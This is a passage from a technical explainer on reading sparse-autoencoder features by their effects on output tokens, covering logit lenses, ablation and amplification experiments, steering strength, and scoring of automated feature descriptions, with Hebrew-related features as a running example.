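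The comparison also favoured the semantic feature more than the matching suggests. The text was chosen to maximise that feature's activation, while the other feature only had to be active. Their decoder directions were matched in length, but the vectors they add also depend on activation, so those could still differ in size. Both measurements used the semantic feature's top token, and there was no particular reason to expect the other feature to affect it. A stricter test would compare each measured change with the one predicted from the feature's logit weight, on text where the feature fires at ordinary strength.

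### Features that steer attention

A feature can affect predictions through attention without directly promoting any particular token. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and each earlier one. The head copies more information from positions whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. For example, a feature that causes heads at later positions to attend to a stretch of Hebrew text could work entirely through its effect on the keys.

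Liu and Deng normalised each decoder direction and multiplied it by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer. They scored each pair of features by the dot product of one feature's query with the other's key, then applied a softmax over all the keys to get simulated attention weights. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten largest weights add up to more than 0.95. A key hub is a feature that receives an average weight above 0.25 from the ten queries that attend to it most.

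By these definitions, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists and 6% are key hubs, compared with 10% and 1% in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. A feature needs to qualify in only one head, but it competes with every other feature in the dictionary, even though only a small fraction are active at once. Llama's dictionary is twice as large, so each feature has more competitors. The formula also omits the rotation these models use to encode position, so it treats every query and key as if they were at the same position.

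Ablation gives better evidence that the features affect attention. In 93% to 100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed its head's attention more than removing a matched feature did, and the change was typically about 100 times as large. Removing a key hub had the larger effect in 88% to 98% of pairs, and the change was typically 9 to 37 times as large.

In both Gemma models, the attention scores peak in the middle layers, where fewer features pass the token tests. A meaningless token list therefore doesn't show that a middle-layer feature is noise. Semantic features in these layers tend to have lower attention scores than the others, though the two groups overlap a lot. In Llama's early layers, features that recognise input tokens can have higher attention scores than the rest, possibly because information about earlier tokens has to be available at later positions.

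### Hebrew features in current models

The table shows eight features with Hebrew-related labels on Neuronpedia. A single feature's highest and lowest weights can be compared with each other, but not with weights from another model.

| Model and layer | Label | Top three tokens | Highest weight | Lowest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untied model, layer 4 | mentions of Hebrew language or scripture | "esses", "-American", a byte fragment | 0.17 | −0.17 |
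| Qwen3-4B, layer 11 | Hebrew | "ListItemText", two pieces of punctuation | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Hebrew characters | " י", " Y", " Yun" | 1.68 | −1.06 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | Hebrew and Arabic characters/phrases | " shu", " respectivamente", "ご" | 0.99 | −0.90 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | Israeli, Hebrew, Tel Aviv | "א", "מ", "ב" | 1.73 | −1.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | Hebrew language | "מ", "ש", "ש" | 1.87 | −1.32 |
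| Gemma-3-4B, layer 29 | Hebrew language and phrases | " ק", " ש", " מ" | 2.33 | −1.16 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 34 | Chabad and Hebrew | "事で", "為に", "Exactly" | 0.99 | −0.89 |

The clearest Hebrew features are in the later layers of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. At layers 22 and 29, all of the top ten tokens are Hebrew, and at layer 29 the highest weight is twice the lowest. But depth alone doesn't determine whether a feature's top tokens match its label. At layer 17, one feature promotes eight Hebrew letters along with "Israeli" and "Israel", while another, whose label also mentions Hebrew, has no Hebrew tokens in its top ten.

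In the four lists without Hebrew tokens, the highest and lowest weights are almost equal in size. Interference would produce this symmetry, since the extremes of a bell curve are about equally far from its centre. However, rough symmetry doesn't prove that a list is noise, because the "Israeli, Hebrew, Tel Aviv" feature is almost as symmetric.

The Gemma-2-27B feature is the most surprising, because it is in layer 34, about three quarters of the way through the model. According to a second label on its page, the feature fires on Hebrew words and their transliterations. This may explain the missing letters, because the token after a transliterated word like "Chabad" is usually in the Latin alphabet.

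In Gemma-2-2B, the letter yod (י) has over twice the weight of any other token, and the next two tokens begin with Y, the usual Latin transliteration of yod. This looks more like a representation of one letter than a prediction of Hebrew text. Since the model has tied embeddings, we would need to check the activating text and run an ablation to be sure.

Some of these labels are also not independent of the token lists. For the Gemma-3 features at layers 17 and 22, Neuronpedia names a labelling method that uses both activations and logits. On Neuronpedia's page for an unrelated feature with a malformed label, the explainer model repeats its inputs, which include the feature's top promoted tokens. A "Hebrew language" label made this way is bound to fit a list of Hebrew letters fairly well. The Qwen3-4B label comes only from activating text, and in that case the two sides disagree. (That feature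 belongs to a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads an MLP layer's input and predicts its output.)

### Lenses that correct for later layers

Several methods try to account for what happens between a feature and the output. They first multiply the decoder direction by a matrix $M_\ell$ for its layer $\ell$, so that the weights become

$$W_U\, M_\ell\, d_i.$$

Plain logit weights use the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

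The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns its matrix by training. For each layer, it fits a linear map plus an offset so that the decoded hidden state matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This corrects for coordinates that drift between layers. (The offset cancels when we ask what a single feature adds.)

The tuned lens's training objective rewards correlation, which is a serious problem for reading features. Suppose an early direction detects Hebrew but does not affect the output. Hebrew text usually continues in Hebrew, so the lens could still learn to translate this direction into Hebrew tokens. The lens would then create the agreement between input and output that we want to test.

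The Jacobian lens replaces correlation with an average of measured sensitivities. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced it in 2026, defines the matrix as

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The derivative describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final residual stream at position $t'$. The average covers a thousand prompts, every position $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. In the toy model, the averaged matrix would turn (0, 0, 1) into (1.6, 1.2, 0) and recover the feature's weights of 4.4 and 4.0 on the Hebrew tokens.

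In tests on Anthropic's Claude models, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agreed closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens gave readable results where the logit lens did not, but in roughly the first third of the model its output was also mostly noise. The researchers still found the logit lens quite useful, and more useful than the tuned lens, which tended to show the answer without the intermediate steps.

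The Jacobian lens averages over later positions, so a high weight can mean that the feature makes a token more likely several words later. A feature that fires on English text about Israel might make "Hebrew" more likely later in the text without making it a likely next token. Restricting the average to the current position avoids this, and the researchers report similar overall results with that version. The lens also describes only small changes, and averaging can cancel out the effects of a feature that promotes a token in some contexts and suppresses it in others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, adds that the lens works mainly with single tokens, like the older lenses.

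Even a perfect lens may capture only a small part of what a representation contains. The Jacobian lens researchers built concept vectors from the model's activations and split each one into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they asked Claude to think of an item in a category and swapped in the lens part of another item's vector, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Most of each vector therefore had little effect on which word the model produced, although these vectors did not come from a sparse autoencoder.

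It is also unclear which models the method works on. The post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did not work on GPT-2, a much smaller model.

Another obstacle is the compute needed to calculate the full matrix. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens a Research Engineer's Analysis*, each prompt requires one backward pass per output coordinate. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, a thousand prompts would need about 2.3 million passes, although the same passes provide the matrices for all layers. We don't need the full matrix to read a single feature. We can add a small multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, finish the run, and divide the change in the logits by that multiple. This takes one extra partial run per prompt, and we can choose prompts on which the feature fires.

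## Checking the reading by removing or amplifying the feature

Logit weights cover only the direct path. To measure a feature's total effect, we have to change the feature and run the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic feature, but their model did almost no computation after the feature's layer. In deeper models, the measured effect depends on the text, the size of the change and what we compare the result with.

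### Measuring the total effect

Removing a feature and measuring the result takes five steps:

1. Choose texts on which the feature is active, weakly as well as strongly, and a position whose next-token prediction we want to measure.
2. Run the model up to the autoencoder's layer, compute the feature activations and decode them to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
3. Put $\hat{x}$ in place of the original activation vector, run the later layers and record the logits.
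4. Subtract $f_i d_i$ from $\hat{x}$, run the later layers again and record the new logits.
5. Subtract the first set of logits from the second.

If $F_c$ stands for all the computation between that layer and the logits in context $c$, the removal effect is

$$\Delta_c = F_c(\hat{x} - f_i d_i) - F_c(\hat{x}).$$

To amplify the feature, we set its activation to a high value $m$ by adding $(m - f_i)\,d_i$ in the formula instead of subtracting $f_i d_i$.

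A negative entry in the removal effect marks a token that the feature was promoting, because removing the feature lowered the token's logit. With amplification, promoted tokens have positive entries. We therefore have to multiply removal effects by −1 before comparing them with logit weights.

A sign error can hide a real effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes one in a toy model with known features. A dictionary direction pointed the opposite way from the feature it matched, but the steering code always pushed in the positive direction. This drove the output below zero, where a ReLU clipped it, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

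We also have to decide where in the text to make the change. Removing a feature only at the final position misses its effects at earlier positions, such as attracting attention from later tokens. Removing it wherever it is active includes those effects but doesn't show which occurrence mattered.

### Why both runs should use the reconstruction

If we took the baseline logits from the original vector $x$ and the ablated logits from the reconstruction, the difference would reflect the loss of both the feature and the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$.

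The toy model from the worked example shows how misleading this can be. At activation 1.5, the Hebrew feature lowers the logit of "the" by 0.6, so removing the feature should raise that logit by 0.6. Suppose the reconstruction error is (0, 0, 1). This error adds 1 to the logit of "the", and switching to the reconstruction removes that contribution. The mixed comparison therefore gives a change of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 in the logit of "the", so the feature appears to promote a token that it suppresses. The logit of "dog" appears to rise by 1, although the feature doesn't affect it.

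Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, use the reconstruction as the baseline for this reason. Comparing $x$ with $x - f_i d_i$ is also valid, and keeps the error in both runs. They do this when they measure how ablation affects task accuracy, as Bricken and colleagues did for the Arabic feature. Either way, the two runs differ by exactly $f_i d_i$.

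The two valid versions can still give different results because later layers are nonlinear, so the same subtraction may have a different effect from a different starting point. A bad reconstruction may also leave the model unable to do the task. Before editing any features, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) test for this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by replacing activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions and measuring how much performance drops. If the drop is large, keeping the reconstruction error in both runs is safer.

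In models that cap their logits, the measured effect of a feature also depends on whether we read the logits before or after the cap. Hoang and colleagues read Gemma-2's logits before the cap. In a check on eight features, the logit differences after the cap departed from those before it by as much as 1.44, which is large compared with many feature effects.

### Removal and amplification answer different questions

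Ablation measures what a feature contributes where the model already uses it, while amplification measures what the feature's direction can do when we add it artificially, often at a strength or in a context that never occurs naturally. If the later layers were linear, the two results would differ only in sign and scale, but a single threshold in those layers is enough to make them differ in other ways.

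Suppose a later neuron in the toy model responds to the Hebrew feature only when the feature's activation exceeds 4, and adds (0, 0, 1) to the stream for each unit above that. Removing the feature at activation 1.5 doesn't affect this neuron, so the logit of "the" rises by 0.6 as before. If we instead clamp the feature to 10 in an English text where it was off, the direct path lowers the logit of "the" by 4, but the neuron raises it by 6, for a net gain of 2. The feature therefore suppresses "the" when judged by ablation but promotes it when judged by amplification. Both measurements are correct, but only the ablation result describes the feature in ordinary use.

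If ablating a feature has little effect, that doesn't prove the model isn't using it, since another feature may do the same job. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three features in the chat model Qwen3-1.7B that all relate to introspection and philosophy. Pushing the model away from any one feature's direction left its recipes and tyre-changing instructions readable. Pushing it away from all three at once produced recipe templates filled with invented codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". Part of this difference comes from the joint push being nearly twice as large.

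Clamping can also mix amplification and ablation without our noticing. Clamping a feature to 5 raises its activation by 5 in a text where it was 0, but lowers it by 3 in a text where it was 8. Averaging the results would combine an amplification with a partial ablation. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, avoids this by adding the same multiple of the decoder direction in every context.

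### TokenChange and what its average hides

TokenChange, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, turns amplification into a single list of tokens. It runs the model on 32 random prompts from the Pile, each 32 tokens long, and records the logits at every position. Then it clamps the feature to a high value, reruns the prompts and averages each token's change in logit over all 1,024 positions:

$$\bar{\Delta}_t = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{c} \left(z_{t,c}^{\text{clamped}} - z_{t,c}^{\text{original}}\right).$$

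An explainer model receives the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most. Unlike logit weights, this list reflects the later layers, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the two methods often led to similar descriptions.

TokenChange must need far more than the 9.9 × 10¹³ operations they estimate for describing all the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a figure that would be the lowest of any of their methods. By their own rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough for fewer than ten runs over the 1,024 positions, and every neuron needs its own clamped run. Collecting activating examples takes 3.2 million tokens, but one pass serves all the neurons, so TokenChange processes more tokens once there are over about 3,100 neurons or features to describe, as there are in a full dictionary.

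The average is a fair summary if the feature has roughly the same effect everywhere, as it would if the direct path dominated. Otherwise, it can hide large effects that occur in only a few contexts. Suppose a feature raises the logit of ש by 4 after Hebrew text and does nothing elsewhere. If Hebrew is about as rare in the Pile as Arabic script, roughly one of the 1,024 positions would be in Hebrew text. The average rise would be about 0.004, so any token whose logit rose by 0.01 everywhere would rank higher. Effects with opposite signs in different contexts would also cancel in the average.

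Duan measured how well the average change in logits represents the change in individual contexts. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added one unit of the feature's decoder direction at the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages, some of which activated the feature strongly and others not at all. Duan then computed the absolute cosine similarity between each context's change in logits and the average change, and averaged these values for each feature. On new passages, groups of features selected from these scored between 0.80 and 0.88 in Pythia-70M, between 0.54 and 0.61 in GPT-2 small, and only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

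At a similarity of 0.2, the average direction accounts for about 4% of a typical effect's squared length, and the rest is specific to the context. Ignoring the sign also makes agreement look better than it is, because exactly opposite effects count as a perfect match. Rounding error might explain part of Gemma's low score if the runs used low-precision arithmetic, because one unit is a very small push in that model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that the residual stream in its chat version has an average length of 772 at layer 20.

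Duan tried to predict which features behave consistently from statistics that need no intervention, including how closely other decoder directions cluster around the feature's own and the overall size of its logit weights. In GPT-2 small, features predicted to behave consistently scored 0.61, against 0.54 for those predicted not to. In Gemma-2-2B, Duan found nothing that predicted this score (the rank correlation was 0.03), so for a Gemma feature we have to run the intervention in several contexts and look at the results separately.

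### Features with the same effect in every context

Hoang and colleagues did this on a much larger scale with ablation. They call their method Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. It removes one feature in up to 64 contexts where the feature is active, treats each change in the logits as a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, and examines how these vectors are arranged. In the simplest arrangement, which they call a directed ray, the vectors all point the same way, though their lengths can differ. The score for this is the average cosine similarity between pairs of effects,

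$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} \cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b),$$

where $n$ is the number of contexts. A feature counts as a ray if its score is at least 0.80.

In the one-layer model, every feature would score close to 1. Hoang and colleagues used three types of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12.

The researchers compared two groups of features. Value-like features relate to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. To find them, they used an existing benchmark where the goal is to change the country the model gives for a city without changing other facts, such as the city's language or continent. An automatic search chose the features to swap. They excluded features with fewer than eight usable effects, and the table shows how the method classified the rest.

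| Arrangement of effects | ReLU autoencoder | TopK autoencoder | Matryoshka autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough evidence | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Directed ray | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One line, in both directions | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Several distinct directions | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Mostly within a few dimensions | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

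Only 25 of these 10,632 features (about 0.2%) are rays. Many more, from 14% with the ReLU autoencoder to 36% with the TopK one, have effects that stay mostly within a few dimensions. As a possible explanation, Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might raise the scores of other countries in one prompt and of other languages in another.

The second group, pointer-like features, relates to operations on whatever the prompt supplies. The researchers selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples in one of four tasks: copying a word, matching words to labels, completing made-up rules and translating. This gave 239 selections across the three autoencoders, with some features selected in more than one task. The method couldn't define an arrangement for 159 of these. Of the other 80, 74 were diffuse, three were rays and three stayed within a few dimensions.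 Rays are no rarer here than among the value-like features. The two groups differ more clearly in that hardly any pointer-like features have effects that fit into a few dimensions.

Failing the ray test does not mean that a feature's top tokens change from one context to the next. The score covers the whole vocabulary, so small changes to a very large number of tokens can outweigh large changes to a few. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers the same 300 Hebrew tokens by 3 logits, and that each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens also moves by a random amount, typically 0.1, that differs between contexts. The squared length of the constant part is 300 × 9 = 2,700, and that of the random part is 256,000 × 0.01 = 2,560. The expected similarity between two contexts is

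$$\frac{2{,}700}{2{,}700 + 2{,}560} \approx 0.51,$$

which is far below 0.80. Yet the 300 Hebrew tokens would be the most affected tokens every time. The low counts therefore show that whole-vocabulary effects are rarely constant, but a reader who wants to know whether a token list is stable should compare the top tokens directly.

The two studies broadly agree about Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, even though one amplified features and the other removed them. With many contexts, an effect's typical similarity to the average effect is roughly the square root of the typical similarity between two effects, so Duan's 0.2 corresponds to about 0.04 on the pairwise scale. A feature that just passes the ray test would score about 0.89 on Duan's scale.

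### Why a copying feature has no fixed token list

In the copying task, the prompt is a string of unrelated words in which a short sequence appears twice. If "enlarged" followed the sequence the first time, the model should output "enlarged" the second time. The words are random, so the right answer changes with every prompt.

Removing a feature might lower the logit of the word to be copied by 3 and change nothing else. If the answer is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, the first effect vector is −3 on "apple" and 0 on every other token, and the second is −3 on "car" and 0 elsewhere. These vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. With 1,000 equally likely answers, two prompts have the same answer one time in 1,000, so the ray score is about 0.001. The average effect on each possible answer is only −0.003, which is too small to notice in a list.

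The feature is still important in every prompt, because a drop of 3 logits divides the odds of the right answer by about 20. We could not see this effect from the feature's logit weights, since later layers determine which word to promote.

We can recover the effect by matching tokens across prompts by their role. Makelov and colleagues use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They measure the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. We can average this difference over sentences with different names because the correct name has the same role in each. For the imaginary copying feature, the equivalent measure is the copied word's logit minus that of another word in the prompt, and removing the feature lowers it by 3 every time.

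Real features behave somewhat like this. With the TopK autoencoder, Hoang and colleagues found five features that were active throughout the copying task. On examples the model had originally answered correctly, removing all five at the last position cut accuracy from 100% to 65.1%. Removing five other features with similar activity left it at 95.7% on average. None of the copying features had a consistent effect on the logits; one was diffuse and four were undefined. Because the test removed all five together, it doesn't show how much each one matters. With the ReLU autoencoder, the same experiment only lowered accuracy to 95.7%, against 98.3% for the comparison features.

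It is unclear how far these results extend. The study covers one layer of one fairly small model, and features nearer the output have fewer later layers to vary their effects. The tasks also don't involve anything like a feature for a script or a language, which seems more likely to be a ray than a feature involved in looking up countries. The classification also has large gaps. Of 19,382 value-like selections, 8,750 had too few usable effects, and more than half of the rest were undefined. Undefined features failed the ray test, so rays are rare however we interpret that category. But we can't assume that the 159 undefined pointer-like selections are diffuse in the same way as the 74.

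### When more strength changes the result

Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero, so the size of the change is fixed, but amplification requires choosing a strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show how much this choice can matter. They varied both the direction and the strength of the push, a layout they call a steering grid.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples often began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers added multiples of its unit-length decoder direction at every token while the model answered questions about itself. They did the same for a similarly labelled feature in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, using open-ended questions about the model's interests. In the table, word variety is the number of different words divided by the total words, relative to unsteered answers. The last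 column gives the share of answers flagged by a common detector of broken text.

| Model | Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Word variety | Flagged as broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 10.4% |
| Qwen | −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 0% |
| Qwen | 0 | 87.5% | 1 | 0% |
| Qwen | +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 0% |
| Qwen | +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 2.1% |
| Gemma | −400 | 2.8% | 0.36 | 13.9% |
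| Gemma | −200 | 61.1% | 0.98 | 0% |
| Gemma | 0 | 97.2% | 1 | 0% |
| Gemma | +200 | 97.2% | 0.89 | 0% |
| Gemma | +400 | 55.6% | 0.51 | 13.9% |

Adding the Qwen direction at +500 made the disclaimers disappear, which should not happen if the direction simply produced them. The model often wrote instead as a contemplative philosopher, describing itself pondering the nature of thought. In Gemma, a collective "we" replaced the disclaimers. It appeared in 5.6% of ordinary answers and in all answers at −200.

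Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes one range of the direction and misses another. That conclusion fits the direction better than the feature. Gemma's clean change of voice happened at a negative strength, and the feature's own activation is never negative. At +200, Gemma's disclaimers were as common as before. Qwen's change happened at a positive strength, but probably one far above any the feature reaches by itself. For comparison, the top-ranked feature in the same dictionary was on average only about 12 units more active in introspective answers than in practical ones.

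The original label may also have been poor. When the researchers gave four of the Qwen feature's top examples to two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7, both described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. If the feature represents introspection, a contemplative voice is much less surprising.

### Choosing a strength

A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the residual stream vector it is added to. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three chat models. At the layers they steered, the vector's average length was 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, so they used maximum strengths of 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. The length also varies within a model. In the text Qwen generates, it is only about 840, so a strength of 500 is about a third of the vector's length in the prompt and well over half in the answer.

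Another method is to fix the size of the effect and adjust the strength for each feature to reach it. This makes different features comparable, but a feature with a weak effect may need an unnaturally large activation. For a separate test that judged steered text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose strengths that produced a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move from the original ones. At a target of 1, the text often degenerated, and one feature for buying things produced long runs of the word "purchase".

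When checking a token list, it is better to choose amplification strengths based on the feature's natural range of activations. We can record its activations on ordinary text, then measure the logit changes at a typical value, at the highest observed value and at a few values above that. If the same tokens top the list at every strength, the choice of strength hardly matters. If new tokens reach the top only above the highest observed value, they result from pushing the feature beyond its normal range, and we should leave them out of its description.

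### Random directions and broken text

A large enough push in any direction will change a model's output, so an amplification experiment needs a control with random directions that disturb the residual stream by the same amount as the feature does. Similarly, Makelov and colleagues point out that an edit replacing the whole activation vector can achieve anything, so its success is trivial.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran this control on the three-feature experiment in Qwen. Subtracting the three directions together at a strength of 500 made the stream about 1.5 times as long and left it with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the original. Random directions at a strength of 1,000 changed the stream almost as much. But the invented codes appeared in 7 of 72 texts with the three features and in 6 of 2,400 with the random directions. They appeared in none of 360 texts with other sets of three features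 suppressed, which were active on practical tasks. The codes are therefore specific to the original three features.

The random directions reduced word variety to 0.65 of its normal level, and the detector flagged 8.5% of the texts, twice the rate for the three features. We should therefore compare a feature's effect with that of equally large random pushes, not with the unsteered model. For a Hebrew feature, we would measure how far ש rises under 50 such pushes and see whether the feature raises it much more. Ablation needs a different control, because the model isn't using a random direction. Removing other features with similar activity, as Hoang and colleagues did, works better there.

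If we generate text, we also have to check that it still makes sense. The detector in the table above flags answers that are under 20 characters long, repeat a word six times in a row or contain a run of at least 21 identical characters. It flagged none of the 96 Qwen answers at +500, although only 12 were free of recycled phrases and had a normal range of words. Another check is the steered text's probability under the unsteered model, but this can favour broken text because repetition is easier to predict than a coherent change of voice. A screen of 50 Qwen features that used both checks found one apparent change of voice, which turned out to be single words separated by commas. Measuring word variety would have caught it, since the ratio of distinct words to total words was 0.09, compared with 0.62 normally.

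We can usually find out which next tokens a feature promotes by measuring the logits on fixed text, without generating anything. Generated text feeds back into the model. If amplifying the feature makes the model write one Hebrew letter, the text now contains Hebrew, and the model would tend to continue in Hebrew even if we switched the feature off again. Fixed text avoids this feedback, so any change in the logits comes from the feature itself.

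## Writing an output-side description and scoring it

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to read a token list for each. An explainer model can read the lists instead and write a phrase or sentence describing each feature. The description depends on which tokens the model receives and on the instructions in its prompt.

### Which tokens the explainer model sees

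Several pipelines show the explainer model both activating text and the tokens the feature promotes. In one prompt, the research group EleutherAI asked the explainer to list the promoted tokens before writing an explanation. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method supplies 24 tokens of text around each activation peak, the peak token itself, and the ten tokens with the highest logit weights.

Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives an example of what the list of promoted tokens adds. An older method that used only activating text described one Gemma-2-2B feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. The feature's top ten promoted tokens were all cities, and the new method labeled it "cities".

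The method also lists the tokens that come right after each activation peak. If they share a pattern, the explainer writes "say" followed by the pattern. One feature that the older method labelled "citation numbers" became "say 8" because the next token was 8 every time. But Lin notes that this feature's top promoted tokens had nothing to do with 8. The label sounds like an output-side description, but it is based only on the tokens in the text. The feature might still promote 8 through later layers, which an ablation could confirm.

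Pipelines differ on whether to include suppressed tokens. Neuronpedia's combined methods leave them out, while *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the explainer the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens and has it write "Say X" or "Don't Say X" accordingly. For many features, the suppressed tokens add little. The ten lowest tokens Neuronpedia lists for the "Hebrew language" feature at layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B include "SalesLT", "crea", "r" and two Kannada words. Adding them to the ten Hebrew strings at the top would double the list without making the feature clearer.

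The best number of tokens depends on the feature. Ten is too many for the "pone" feature and too few for the feature that promotes words in capitals. Giving the explainer the logit weights along with the tokens would help in both cases, because the weights show where the large values stop.

### VocabProj, TokenChange and MaxAct

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three kinds of description, all written by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. VocabProj descriptions came from the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest logit weights. TokenChange descriptions came from the top and bottom 20 tokens by average logit change. MaxAct descriptions, the usual input-side kind, came from the five sentences that activated the feature most strongly.

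Feature 5635, from an MLP layer of Gemma-2-2B, shows how the three descriptions can differ. The researchers' blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, reports that the feature fires on words like "Inauguration" and "Election" and is most associated with output tokens like "week", "day" and "year". The MaxAct description is about political events and milestones. The VocabProj description mentions units of time and adds the explainer's own guess that the feature probably concerns scheduling or planning events. The TokenChange description also mentions time periods, along with "programming or markup elements" that look like noise from the token list.

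The VocabProj prompt states that the list may contain noise and instructs the explainer to write one specific sentence about a shared theme. It also instructs the explainer to ignore differences in language between the words and not to mention them. This instruction is sensible for a feature that promotes "dog", "perro" and "Hund", but poor for the Hebrew feature, whose top tokens have little in common except their script.

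The prompt also gives the explainer no way to answer that the tokens have no theme. The prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* allows the answer "Uninterpretable" and has the explainer rate its confidence. Another gap, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge as a simplification, is that the prompt doesn't separate promoted tokens from suppressed ones. A feature described as "Hebrew letters" could therefore be one that suppresses them.

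### Testing a description against inputs and outputs

The researchers scored every description with two tests. The first, the input test, checks whether the description identifies text that activates the feature:

1. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones.
2. The researchers run the model on all ten and record the feature's highest activation in each sentence.
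3. The description passes if the average for the first five is higher than the average for the other five.

This test is easy to pass. Suppose the description of a Hebrew feature is "foreign languages", and Gemini writes its five sentences in French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Hebrew. If the feature's activation is 5 on the Hebrew sentence and 0 on the rest, the averages are 1 and 0, and the description passes.

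The score of a meaningless description depends on how often the feature fires. If the feature stays off in all ten sentences, the result is a tie at zero, which counts as a failure. An ordinary neuron has a nonzero activation on almost any text, so ties are rare and a meaningless description would pass about half the time. Input scores for neurons therefore can't be compared with those for sparse autoencoder features.

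The output test checks whether the description matches what the model writes when the feature is amplified:

1. The model continues three short openings, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens each. It does this at four clamping values, which gives 12 texts.
2. The researchers repeat this for two other features chosen at random.
3. A judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the description and the three sets of texts, and has to pick the set that matches.

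A judge that guesses at random is right a third of the time. If a judge recognises the right set for some share of the features and guesses for the rest, that share is $(3s-1)/2$, where $s$ is its score. A score of 50% therefore means that the judge recognised the right set for only a quarter of the features.

Two of the four clamping values are negative, so half the texts come from the model being pushed away from the feature's direction. For a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the positive texts were full of epidemics and crises, while the negative ones were about films, prices and software. Since a feature's activation can't be negative, the negative texts give the judge no evidence of what the feature promotes, and they probably make the test harder.

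The researchers checked the judge against three graduate students on 100 features. A statistical test supported using the judge in place of human annotators, and the judge did better than the students. In a separate check, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features directly. MaxAct did better on inputs, VocabProj did better on outputs, and combining all three methods did best on both. The researchers note that the raters may have favoured MaxAct on inputs, because they compared its descriptions with the same data used to produce them.

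### The results

The full study used 40 random features per layer from each dictionary, totaling 4,160 in Gemma-2-2B, 2,560 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,880 in GPT-2 small. It also included 2,560 MLP neurons from the chat version of Llama. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed in the four main groups, with 95% margins of about 1 to 3 points. MaxAct++ is a more elaborate input-side method that writes several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the activations. The "raw" methods give the explainer model all the evidence at once, while "joined" puts the three finished descriptions end to end.

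| Description | Gemma residual, input | Gemma residual, output | Gemma MLP, input | Gemma MLP, output | Llama residual, input | Llama residual, output | Llama chat neurons, input | Llama chat neurons, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| MaxAct++ | – | – | – | – | – | – | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 18.2 | 64.2 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
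| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 | 21.4 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| Raw, MaxAct and VocabProj | 66.9 | 52.0 | 56.6 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 40.7 |
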